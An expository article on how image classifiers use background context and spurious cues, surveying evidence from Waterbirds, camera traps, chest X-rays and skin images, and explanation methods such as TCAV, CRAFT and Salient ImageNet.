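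The correction accounts for the small number of photographs but not for how they were chosen. With 1,000 animals of each kind, selected in the same way, the corrected factor would be 1,001. More photographs chosen this way would only make the classifier more confident in the wrong rule. If the animals' shapes also separate the classes perfectly, nothing in the training set favors a rule based on shape over one based on snow.

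A stronger cue is therefore not always better. A factor of 40 that developers have checked where people use the classifier is safer than an unbounded factor from a single collection. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) uses a photograph of a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa to show how an unusual background can mislead. A classifier that had learned to associate spotted cats in snow with snow leopards could easily mistake the cheetah for one.

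### Gains in familiar places and losses elsewhere

Whether a classifier should use the desk or ignore it depends on how often the setting changes. Suppose mice and soap are equally common, and the object's outline points to the right answer 90% of the time, which shifts the odds by a factor of 9. A classifier that uses only the outline is right 90% of the time in every setting.

A second classifier also uses the desk, with the factors learned in offices. A visible desk, with a factor of 40, outweighs the outline, with a factor of 9, but a missing desk does not. In offices, this classifier identifies 98% of the mice and 88% of the soap bars, for an average of 93.1%. Where half the photographs of each object show a desk, it labels everything on a desk a mouse, and its accuracy drops to 70%.

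Relying on the desk therefore raises recognition by 3.1 percentage points in offices but lowers it by 20 points elsewhere. It helps overall only if fewer than about 13% of the photographs were taken outside offices.

If the outline is hidden, however, the classifier can only guess without using the desk, and is right 50% of the time. Using the desk raises its accuracy to 89% in offices and leaves it at 50% elsewhere, so accuracy doesn't fall in either setting. The association does harm when it reverses or when it outweighs correct evidence from the object.

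This fits what researchers have found in people. Oliva and Torralba write that the influence of context is evident when an object is small, camouflaged or partly hidden. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) found that, in low-resolution images, people shown only an object's context recognized it about as well as people shown only its appearance.

### The case against suppressing backgrounds

Many methods for making classifiers more reliable try to stop them from using the background at all. Some train the network to focus on the object, and others paste objects onto unusual backgrounds. Janouskova and colleagues argue that researchers too readily dismiss frequent combinations of object and background as spurious.

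Backgrounds may contain information that the object does not supply. Taesiri and colleagues divided ImageNet photographs into a rectangle containing the object and everything outside it, then trained a separate classifier on each part. The background classifier correctly identified nearly 75% of the images that the object classifier got wrong. This is strong evidence that the two parts complement each other within ImageNet, but it does not show how much of the background's information would still be useful in photographs from another source.

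Janouskova and colleagues tested the premise that suppressing the background discards its useful part along with the misleading part. They compared whole photographs with crops that contained little except the object, using ConvNeXt, a network trained on ImageNet, and SigLIP2, a model that matches images to written descriptions.

The last premise is that suppression is unnecessary, because a system can use context selectively. Their own method, RCOR (Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition), works in three steps:

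1. A detector that does not need to know the class proposes boxes around possible objects. It gives each box *k* an objectness score *w_k*, which measures how much the contents look like a complete object.
2. The classifier labels each crop, with confidence *p_k*, and the whole image, with confidence *p_F*. The method keeps the crop with the highest product *w_k* · *p_k*.
3. If this product is greater than *w_1* · *p_F*, where *w_1* is the highest objectness score in the image, the crop's label becomes the answer. Otherwise the answer is the label of the whole image.

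Janouskova and colleagues illustrate the problem with two images classified by CLIP, another model that matches images to text. For the first image, CLIP labelled the crop "plug" with 46% confidence and the whole image "car" with 80%, and RCOR correctly chose "car". For the second, CLIP labelled the crop "apple" with 99% confidence and the whole image "tennis ball" with 89%, and RCOR correctly chose "apple".

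The table gives accuracy in per cent. CounterAnimal contains animal photographs with common or rare backgrounds. Hard ImageNet has 15 classes that are closely tied to their backgrounds. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects with controlled changes of background and viewpoint, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong.

| Test images | ConvNeXt: whole | Crop | RCOR | SigLIP2: whole | Crop | RCOR |
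|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.4 | 82.1 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| CounterAnimal, common | 87.3 | 89.2 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 92.6 |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3 | 76.4 | 81.3 | 74.4 | 57.3 | 73.1 |
| CounterAnimal, rare | 71.6 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.4 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.7 | 39.3 | 37.9 | 60.7 | 59.4 | 64.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4 | 30.0 | 25.6 | 60.9 | 64.6 | 65.9 |

The crops lowered SigLIP2's accuracy by about 5 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and by 17 on Hard ImageNet. Part of this loss comes from the detector, which sometimes selects the wrong object, so the loss is an imperfect measure of how much the background helps recognition. When Janouskova and colleagues used the true label to help find the object in Hard ImageNet, combining the crop with the whole image gave higher accuracy than the whole image alone.

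The gains on unusual backgrounds also have more than one cause. Trimming the margins of each photograph, without locating the object, raised ConvNeXt's accuracy on ObjectNet to 37.5%, close to the 39.3% for object crops. Much of that improvement may come from showing the object larger. On ImageNet-A, accuracy with the same trimming was only 13.8%, so locating the object mattered more there.

RCOR came close to the better of the two approaches in most tests and often exceeded it. Janouskova and colleagues attribute some of this to the general benefit of combining two predictions. Even so, the results support their main claim that a system can do better on unusual backgrounds without giving up context entirely.

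### The case for suppression

The main argument for suppression is that developers often cannot know whether an association will hold where people use the classifier. The factor of 40 comes from past photographs, and a new photograph of a desk cannot show whether the factor has changed. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, mention a cow in the ocean as an image that can fool recognition networks. If a wrong answer is dangerous, a developer may sensibly give up a few points of accuracy in familiar places to avoid a large loss elsewhere.

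RCOR does not remove this uncertainty, because it compares confidence, and a classifier that has learned a misleading background can be very confident. Janouskova and colleagues tested RCOR on Spawrious, a set of artificial images of dog breeds in which each breed has its own kind of background during training and a different one in the test. ConvNeXt was right 37.9% of the time on whole images. After further training on crops, its accuracy on crops alone was 94.3%, but using RCOR to bring the whole image back into the decision lowered it to 83.0%.

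Suppression need not lower accuracy on ordinary photographs either. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, adjust a trained network so that its attribution maps concentrate on chosen concepts. A language model first lists concepts for each class, such as "wings" and "long beak" for a bird. A segmentation program finds them in the photographs and marks their regions. Further training then rewards the network for attributing its prediction to these regions and penalises it for attributing the prediction to anything else. For every pixel outside the regions, the penalty is

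−log(1 − *Φ*)

where *Φ* is the pixel's value in the attribution map, between 0 and 1. A value of 0.1 costs about 0.1, and a value of 0.9 costs 2.3. Another term encourages the network to keep its predictions, because training on the maps alone sharply reduced accuracy.

With only 1,500 photographs, three for each of 500 ImageNet classes, Elisha and colleagues raised the accuracy of ViT-B, a widely used network, from 16.1% to 26.1% on ImageNet-A, from 35.1% to 42.3% on ObjectNet, and from 81.5% to 82.6% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. In a separate comparison, leaving out the penalty for the other regions reduced accuracy on ImageNet-A from 24.1% to 19.1% and hardly changed accuracy on ordinary photographs. Suppression therefore clearly helped on ImageNet-A and did almost no harm on ordinary photographs, contrary to what the crops suggested.

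One possible reason is that the method does not suppress all context. The network still sees the whole photograph, not just a crop, and the list of concepts may include background objects, since Elisha and colleagues accept that a branch can help to identify a lorikeet and water a duck. When they used the outline of the whole object instead of the concepts, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 80.3%. The loss of context may explain this drop, but the concept regions also picked out particular parts of the object, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

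The choice of acceptable context comes from a language model's general knowledge. Associating ducks with water is reasonable, but it does not show how many ducks will be on grass in the photographs people submit.

### Supplying context separately

Developers who know something about the setting can supply that information separately instead of letting the network infer it from the background. Janouskova and colleagues tried this with photographs of fungi, whose species are closely tied to their habitats. Removing the background from these photographs had lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy from 47.6% to 45.0%. They then adjusted the predictions of a larger version of the network according to how often each species occurs in each habitat, which they calculated from existing records.

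Adding the habitat raised accuracy from 43.5% to 47.3% for whole photographs and from 44.0% to 48.2% for crops. Adding the month when the fungus was found raised accuracy by 1.7 and 1.8 points, respectively. The method assumes that the image and the habitat are independent once the species is known. This is doubtful for whole photographs, which often show the habitat, and more plausible for crops. The slightly larger gains for crops would be expected if the method counted some of the same evidence twice when using whole photographs.

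This approach requires reliable records, which most photographs lack, but it makes the influence of context explicit. A developer could replace the frequencies to adapt the system to a region where the species grow in different habitats, without retraining the network.

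## How both kinds of cue get into image datasets

A network learns from its training photographs how strongly a desk suggests a mouse, so its cues depend on how people took, gathered and labelled those photographs. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, divides spurious correlations by origin. World-induced correlations, such as the one between waterbirds and water, exist outside the dataset. Sampling-induced correlations arise because the collected images differ from the world, for example if a photographer's signature appears on pictures of waterbirds but not landbirds.

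This division suggests a simple rule: associations from an object's function or habitat are useful context, and those from the collection process are spurious. The survey instead calls both kinds spurious when the feature is irrelevant to the task, and notes that the background would be relevant for sorting the same photographs by habitat. Whether the simple rule works depends on how each kind of association arises and where it is likely to hold.

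### Function and habitat

People wear plasters on fingers, use computer mice on desks and sail ships on water. These pairings have causes outside any dataset, so they should reappear in photographs from another source that show the objects in use. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the counterexample of a sailing boat on a trailer.

Habitats vary more, because the same animal can live in different landscapes. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that the accuracy of wildlife classifiers sometimes falls "catastrophically" in a new region. They attribute this to both new backgrounds and species missing from the training images, so the drop does not measure the effect of background alone. The change of scenery can be large. *WildIng* (2026) evaluates a wildlife model on images from the African savanna and from the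 southwestern United States, where semi-arid desert and woodland predominate. A zoo replaces the animal's habitat and can add a cue of its own, such as the wires in Singla and Feizi's cougar example.

### The habits of photographers

Photographers tend to show things in typical places, which can make a real association look stronger than it is. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrates this with three photographs of cows labelled by a commercial recognition service. For cows on a pasture, the service returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For another seaside photograph, it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

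Image search probably adds to the effect. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) describes UnRel, a set of photographs of objects in unusual situations, collected by searching for combinations such as "person ride giraffe". A search for "giraffe" alone would mostly return ordinary scenes. Associations between objects and their usual scenes may hold for an app whose users take similar photographs, but there is less reason to expect them in images from a security camera or a robot.

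Backgrounds are still linked to labels when automatic cameras take the pictures instead of photographers. Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which are triggered by heat or motion. Beery, Van Horn and Perona used 57,868 images from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. They trained a network on images from ten cameras, then tested it on images from the same cameras on other days and from nine new cameras. The error rate was 19.06% on images from the familiar cameras and 41.04% on images from the new ones.

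The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably does not explain the difference. When the researchers cropped the images to the animals, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. Cropping roughly halved the gap, from 22 percentage points to 11, which suggests that the surroundings accounted for much of it. Lighting and camera angle also differed between cameras, and cropping does not remove those differences.

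Each camera had its own mix of species and a background that hardly changed, so a network could learn which animals visit which spot. That knowledge is accurate for the training cameras but doesn't help with a new one. Using four times as many images per camera raised accuracy on crops from new cameras only from 80.6% to 83.4%.

### Traces of the recording process

Other cues come from the equipment or from how people store and process the images. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known case in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs from Flickr. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag, a small line of text in the corner. The paper compares a deep neural network with an older classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise local patterns in an image.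 Both scored well on the test set.

Cutting out the tag significantly weakened the older classifier's evidence for "horse" but had almost no effect on the deep network. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The deep network had a different fault. The researchers had padded the edges of the photographs to make them square, and the padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue, which the network used as a sign of an aeroplane. Researchers call such behaviour "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's facial expressions.

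The metal token in chest X-rays is a similar trace, but the evidence about it is less direct than many accounts suggest. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 X-rays from the three hospital systems. They trained one network to detect pneumonia and another to identify the hospital, and the heatmaps that highlighted the token came from the hospital network. These heatmaps do not show that the pneumonia network used the token, although Bell and Wang attribute the finding to that network.

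There is stronger evidence that the pneumonia network used the hospital's identity in some form. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Zech and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Sorting the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new X-rays from both combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone, 0.733 on those from the NIH alone and 0.815 on those from the third site, in Indiana.

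They then varied the link between hospital and disease. Each training set had the same number of patients from each hospital and the same overall rate of pneumonia. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rate was 9% at Mount Sinai and 1% at the NIH, the AUCs were 0.860 and 0.650. The stronger link raised the AUC at the training hospitals but not in Indiana.

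Erasing the token would not have solved the problem. Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough for the network trained to identify hospitals to recognize an image's source with at least 95% confidence.

Colour calibration patches are an easily visible cue in some photographs of skin. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, examined images from the ISIC archive, which is widely used in skin cancer research. The patches appeared in 8,973 of 19,298 images of benign lesions (46%) and in none of the 2,506 images of malignant ones. Even with Laplace's correction for small samples, a patch multiplies the odds that a lesion is benign by more than 1,100, while a missing patch roughly halves them.

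A patch in an image of a malignant lesion is therefore especially dangerous. Nauta and colleagues inserted patches into malignant images and found that misdiagnoses increased significantly. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) reports a similar test in which ResNet-18, a small standard network, correctly identified 57% of malignant lesions without a patch and 37% with one. The same conditions would arise in a clinic that places patches beside lesions before diagnosis.

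Associations of this kind usually hold only while the equipment and procedures stay the same.

### Labels that create associations

Each ImageNet photograph has one label, even when it shows several objects. The label "computer mouse" does not specify which part of the picture is the mouse. If a desk appears in most of the mouse photographs, the network has little basis for separating the mouse from the desk.

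Some images do not contain the object named in their label. Beery, Van Horn and Perona describe this problem in Snapshot Serengeti, a collection of more than three million camera-trap images. One species label can cover up to ten frames, although the animal may appear in only a few of them. A network trained on the frames without the animal learns to associate empty savanna with the animal's name.

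Labelling whole classes at once can also create associations. In Animals with Attributes, a dataset for recognising properties such as "spots", annotators assigned the properties to each species rather than to each photograph. Many images therefore have exactly the same labels, as Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* point out. The properties include "smelly", which no photograph can show, so a network can predict it only from other things the smelly species have in common.

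Differences between annotators can have the same effect. Zech and colleagues labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays with a program that counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility. The other two sites had stricter labels. Part of the association between hospital and pneumonia may therefore come from the labelling rather than the patients.

The list of labels can also introduce cues. ImageNet's usual classes don't include anglers, so in training, a photo of a person holding up a tench is only ever labelled as a fish. Associations that come from labels tend to persist wherever people use the same labelling scheme, including in the test set. People can find them by comparing the labels with what the images show.

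### Waterbirds, an association made on purpose

People also create associations deliberately. An attacker can plant a misleading pattern in the training data, and researchers build datasets with such patterns to test whether a network will rely on them. The best known of these datasets is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They placed birds from one collection of photographs on backgrounds from another. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

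Bird type and background together define four groups. The worst group is the one on which a classifier has the lowest accuracy. It is usually waterbirds on land, the smallest group, with 56 of the 4,795 training images. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiment, ResNet-50 reached an average accuracy of 97.3% on test images but 60.0% on the worst group.

Le and colleagues varied the share of birds with the "wrong" background but kept the size of the training set fixed. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy in per cent.

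| Training birds on the "wrong" background | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98 | 98 | 84 | 83 |
| 25% | 99 | 95 | 74 | 90 |
| 5% | 99 | 78 | 46 | 91 |
| 0% | 99 | 34 | 22 | 94 |

The test used the same birds on both backgrounds, so the differences within each pair come from the background. When half the training birds had the "wrong" background, the background hardly affected accuracy. When only 5% did, it changed accuracy on waterbirds by 45 percentage points. Even then, accuracy on waterbirds on land was more than twice as high as with no such exceptions in training.

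The researchers chose the 95% figure, so there is no reason to expect it elsewhere. But the direction of the association is realistic, because waterbirds do spend more time on water than landbirds. Calling the background spurious here reflects a decision that the classifier should rely on the bird.

### Why training picks these cues up

Training usually adjusts a network to make its average error on the training images as small as possible:

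*L* = (1/*n*) · [ℓ(*f*(*x_1*), *y_1*) + … + ℓ(*f*(*x_n*), *y_n*)]

Here *n* is the number of images, *f*(*x_i*) is the network's prediction for image *i*, *y_i* is its label, and ℓ measures how wrong the prediction is. Any feature that improves the predictions lowers the loss, wherever it is in the image. On Waterbirds, the background alone gives the right answer for 95% of the training images. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training images, so a network can misclassify all of them and still be almost 99% accurate on the training set.

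The order in which networks learn features also matters. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, average test accuracy was already 93.8%, but worst-group test accuracy was 6.7%. With full training, the network classified every training image correctly, and worst-group test accuracy rose to 60.0%. This suggests that the network learned the background before the birds, and memorised some exceptions without learning a rule that worked for new ones.

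Sagawa and colleagues also trained the network to minimise the error of whichever group was doing worst. With early stopping, this raised worst-group accuracy from 6.7% to 86.0%. The network was therefore capable of learning more about the birds, and the 6.7% figure came largely from training it to minimise average error.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also reports that networks tend to prefer simple features and to rely on a misleading feature when it is less noisy than the relevant ones. For example, a tag that always looks the same is easier to learn than a horse, which can face any direction. But the survey also cites evidence that networks sometimes learn a misleading feature that is no easier to learn than the relevant one, so simplicity only partly explains why they rely on misleading features.

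These pressures apply equally to useful context. Minimizing average error favors a desk or a source tag according to how well it predicts the training labels, regardless of whether it will keep predicting labels in new data.

### Skateboards without people

Singh and colleagues studied what happens when a familiar companion is missing. They used COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday photographs in which each image can have several labels. To measure how much a classifier's recognition of an object *b* depended on a companion *c*, they computed

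bias(*b*, *c*) = (average predicted probability of *b* in images of *b* with *c*) / (average predicted probability of *b* in images of *b* without *c*)

The classifier gave "skateboard" an average probability 7.36 times as high when a person was also present. Kim and colleagues rebuilt the experiment from scratch and got a ratio of 3.41, so the strength of the dependence varies with the trained model.

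The table shows five pairs from the study, with training counts from Kim and colleagues. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the classifier ranks images with the object above images without it.

| Object and companion | Training images with companion | Without | Average precision with companion | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skateboard, person | 2,473 | 38 | 91.3 | 14.8 |
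| Skis, person | 2,180 | 29 | 91.5 | 2.8 |
| Tennis racket, person | 2,336 | 24 | 97.6 | 53.5 |
| Keyboard, mouse | 860 | 601 | 85.0 | 44.6 |
| Cup, dining table | 3,186 | 3,140 | 68.1 | 33.0 |

Across the 20 most affected objects, average precision was 66.2 with the companion and 24.5 without it. Kim and colleagues obtained 65.0 and 23.9.

These figures probably overstate the effect for some objects. Average precision tends to fall when an object is rare in the test set, and only 24 test images showed a skateboard without a person, compared with 1,068 with both. Skateboards without people also appeared from more varied angles, which makes them harder to recognise. But rarity cannot explain the result for cups, because the test set had about as many cups without a dining table (1,514) as with one (1,449).

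An imbalance in the training images does not fully determine the outcome either. Tennis rackets appeared without people even less often than skis did, yet the classifier recognised them far better. Each result, however, is based on ten or fewer test images.

Singh and colleagues also trained a version in which only half of the network's final features learned from objects without their companions. Average precision rose from 14.8 to 34.4 for skateboards without people and fell only from 91.3 to 90.8 for skateboards with people. At least part of the original failure therefore came from a dependence that different training could reduce.

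COCO-Stuff has a separate label for "person", which ImageNet's usual classes lack, but the classifier still relied on people to recognise skateboards. Removing the companion's label from images that showed both members of a pair made little difference, raising the average for objects without their companions from 24.5 to 25.2.

### Cases that break the rule

The skateboard does not fit the rule that an object's function produces contextual cues and image collection produces spurious ones. Skateboards are associated with people because people ride them. But skateboards also lie in hallways and hang in shops, and only 1.5% of the skateboard images in the training set showed one without a person. Photographers' choices had made the association stronger in the dataset than it is in the world. The classifier learned a real association but overestimated its strength, so neither function nor collection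 alone explains the failure.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the older classifier recognised some horses in the photographs by the source tag and others by wooden hurdles and similar riding equipment. The hurdles are a mixed case. They are context by origin, because they appear in the photographs when people jump over them on horses, but they would not help a classifier find horses in a field.

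Traces of the recording process can carry real information. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Among patients with portable X-rays, pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could distinguish their images without error. Within this hospital, traces of the scanner would help predict pneumonia as long as the departments kept their equipment and their mix of patients, even though these traces are not signs of disease in the lungs.

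An association can have a sound medical basis and hold in many hospitals, yet still make a classifier unreliable. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so tubes often appear in X-rays with that diagnosis. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Because the treatment is common practice, such a network might also do well on X-rays from other hospitals. But in an emergency department, it could miss patients with a collapsed lung who do not yet have a tube.

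## How concept explanations find background cues in a classifier

Concept-level explanations start from the trained network, so nobody needs to know the background cues in advance. Researchers look for patterns that raise the score of a class, measure the effect of each pattern, and then check whether it belongs to the object. A doctor knows that chest tubes accompany collapsed lungs and can look for them in X-rays, but nobody can list everything that appears beside a plaster or a hummingbird in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training photographs each.

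### Testing a suspected concept

Someone who suspects that a classifier uses arms to recognise dumbbells can check with TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The method has four steps:

1. The user collects photographs of the concept, here arms, and a set of random photographs.
2. The network processes both sets, and the user records the numbers it computes in one of its layers.
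3. A simple classifier learns a flat boundary between the two sets of numbers. The concept vector *v* is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the arms.
4. For every photograph *x* of a dumbbell, the user calculates whether a small step in the direction *v* would raise or lower the "dumbbell" logit.

The fourth step gives the sensitivity

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

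where *f*(*x*) is the list of numbers in the chosen layer and *h* is the rest of the network, which turns them into the logit. The gradient ∇*h* shows how steeply the logit rises with each number. The TCAV score is the share of photographs with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV = (photographs of the class with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (all photographs of the class)

A score of 0.9 means that a step towards "arms" raises the "dumbbell" logit for 90% of the dumbbell photographs. The score doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a concept that raises the logit very slightly for every photograph still scores 1. In the last layer before the output, the logit is a weighted sum of the features, so a step towards "arms" changes it by the same amount for every photograph, and the score can only be 0 or 1.

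Any set of pictures produces a vector, even if they have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random photographs, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This check removed a high score for "dotted" in the class "zebra" in one layer.

Only 30 pictures of each concept were enough to show that "arms" mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested. "Siberian husky" was important for "dogsled", and "female" was highly relevant to "apron". None of these concepts is part of the object, but huskies pull sleds and people hold dumbbells.

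To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions, and tested them on photographs without captions to measure how much each relied on the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test. All four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption for cabs, while for cucumbers, reliance on the picture grew as the share of wrong captions rose. Fifty crowd workers looked at attribution maps for two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

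This is good evidence that TCAV can compare two cues the user already has in mind, but TCAV cannot reveal a cue that nobody thought to test. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that TCAV's concept vectors can also be inconsistent across layers, overlap with other concepts and depend on where in the image the concept appears.

### Extracting concepts from the network

CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization for Explainability; Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) finds concepts without requiring the user to guess them first. It starts with all the images the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, because the aim is to explain the network and not the human labels. It cuts these images into crops and records the network's activations for each crop at one layer in a large table *A*, with one row per crop.

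The next step is non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones:

*A* ≈ *U* *W*ᵀ

The columns of *W* are concept vectors, which together form the concept bank. Each row of *U* gives the amount of every concept in one crop. All the entries are zero or positive, so the method describes a crop by adding concepts, never subtracting them. A user then looks at the crops with the largest amount of a concept and names the concept. If these crops seem to mix several things, the user can take the 10% of crops with the most of that concept and repeat the factorisation at an earlier layer.

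To measure importance, Fel and colleagues multiply the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1 and observe how the network's output *Y* varies. The importance of concept *i* is its total Sobol index, a measure from statistics:

*S_i* = E[Var(*Y* | all multipliers except *M_i*)] / Var(*Y*)

A concept's index is the share of the output's variation that remains, on average, when only that concept's multiplier *M_i* still changes. If the output is 3*M_1* + *M_2*, the variances are in the ratio 9 to 1, so the first concept has an index of 90% and the second 10%. The index has no sign, so a concept that lowers a class's score gets the same importance as one that raises it by the same amount.

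For "chain saw", CRAFT produced six concepts in ResNet-50, which seem to be the engine, the blade, human heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks. The last four are not part of the saw. Fel and colleagues also used CRAFT to explain why the network mislabelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts looked like "dirt" and "ski pants", which are common in photographs of people using shovels, including to clear snow. The network seems to have treated the legs of the spacesuit as ski pants.

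The names are a person's interpretation of a few crops, so it matters whether they help people predict what the network will do. Fel and colleagues tested this with the husky and wolf photographs. Participants studied the classifier's answers with or without explanations, then predicted its answers for new images. Over three sessions, they were right 62% of the time without explanations, 82% with the best heatmap method, and 94% with CRAFT. But on a harder task with two species of fox, people with CRAFT did worse than people with no explanation. The gain may therefore depend on the classifier using a cue as easy to see and name as snow.

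### Asking people about individual neurons

CRAFT has to be run and interpreted class by class. Singla and Feizi's dataset, Salient ImageNet, came from a procedure that crowd workers could apply to hundreds of classes. It uses the individual features in the last layer before the output, which the logit formula already combines into a score. The importance of feature *j* for class *c* is

*IV_cj* = *w_cj* · *r̄_j*

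where *w_cj* is the feature's weight for the class and *r̄_j* is its average strength in the training images that the network assigns to the class. This is the average size of one term in the logit. If a feature has a weight of 0.5 and an average strength of 2, it adds 1 to the logit on average.

Singla and Feizi took the features from a robust ResNet-50, which they had trained to resist small image changes meant to fool it. The features of robust networks match visible properties more often than those of ordinary networks. For each of 232 classes, the researchers chose the five most important features, 1,160 in all.

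For each feature, crowd workers saw five photographs that strongly activated it, along with heatmaps and versions of the photographs that amplified the feature. They also saw the name and definition of the class and three more photographs of the object. Singla and Feizi counted a feature as spurious if most workers placed it outside the object, which happened for 160 of the 1,160 features. Of the 232 classes, 93 had at least one spurious feature. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious.

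The researchers had chosen the 232 classes with the highest and lowest accuracy, so the sample was not random. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the study to all 1,000 classes and found that 630 of 5,000 features were spurious, affecting 357 classes. The share of affected classes fell only from 40% to 36%, so the choice of classes explains little of the original result. Both counts probably miss some cues, since the workers saw only five features per class and, in the smaller study, spurious features were more common among those ranked fourth and fifth than among the top three.

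An ordinary network may not use the same cues as the robust network. Singla and Feizi tested this by adding noise to individual features and measuring how much the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell. For "Band-Aid", noise on a feature outside the plaster lowered accuracy by 43.1 percentage points, while noise of almost the same total strength on a feature of the plaster itself lowered it by only 6.2.

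Singla and Feizi give results for 15 classes in which noise on the spurious feature lowered accuracy more than noise on the object did, but the spurious region often received more noise in total. When they made the amounts of noise similar, noise on the object had the larger effect in four of the 15 classes. For "house finch", noise on a part of the bird lowered accuracy by 60.0 points, compared with 24.6 points for noise on a feature outside the bird. The noise test supports the claim that networks use the surroundings, but it is less reliable for ranking the object against the background.

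The same neuron can receive opposite labels in different classes. One neuron in the extended study seems to respond to mountains. Workers judged it part of the object for "volcano" and "valley", but spurious for "marmot" and "ski". Singla and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious feature can be useful. For example, a bright flame may hide the matchstick, and the flame is then good evidence that a matchstick is there.

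### Splitting a logit into components

Looking at one neuron at a time can miss a cue that the network represents with many neurons. In Singla and Feizi's robust network, the five leading neurons for "hummingbird" respond to similar photographs, and none of them reveals the bird feeder. *Spurious Features Everywhere* introduced class-wise neural principal component analysis (PCA) to find such cues. PCA is a standard way of finding the main directions in which a set of measurements varies.

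For a class *c*, the method lists the terms of the logit for one image:

*ψ* = (*w_c1* · *r_1*, *w_c2* · *r_2*, …)

The entries of this list add up to the logit, apart from the constant *b_c*. Let *ψ̄* be the average list over the training images of the class. PCA finds directions *v_1*, *v_2* and so on, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other, along which the images of the class differ most from this average. The difference between one image and the average is then a sum of steps along these directions:

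*ψ* − *ψ̄* = *a_1* · *v_1* + *a_2* · *v_2* + …, with *a_l* = (*ψ* − *ψ̄*) · *v_l*

Adding up the entries on both sides turns this into a formula for the logit:

*z_c* = *α_1* + *α_2* + … + constant, with *α_l* = *a_l* × (sum of the entries of *v_l*)

The constant is the average logit of the class, and *α_l* is how much component *l* raises or lowers the logit for this image.

Suppose there are only two features, and in one image their terms exceed their averages by 1 and 3. If the directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the step along the first is 0.6 · 1 + 0.8 · 3 = 3. The entries of that direction sum to 1.4, so the first component contributes 3 · 1.4 = 4.2. The step along the second is 0.8 · 1 − 0.6 · 3 = −1, and its entries sum to 0.2, so the second component contributes −0.2. Together they add 4.0 to the average logit, the same as 1 + 3, because the method regroups the network's terms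 without changing its calculation.

### Growing a picture from grey

To see what a component stands for, the researchers start with a plain grey image and adjust its pixels step by step to make *α_l* as large as possible, while limiting the total change. This requires a robust network, because an ordinary one would produce meaningless noise. For one "hummingbird" component, the resulting image showed a feeder with no bird.

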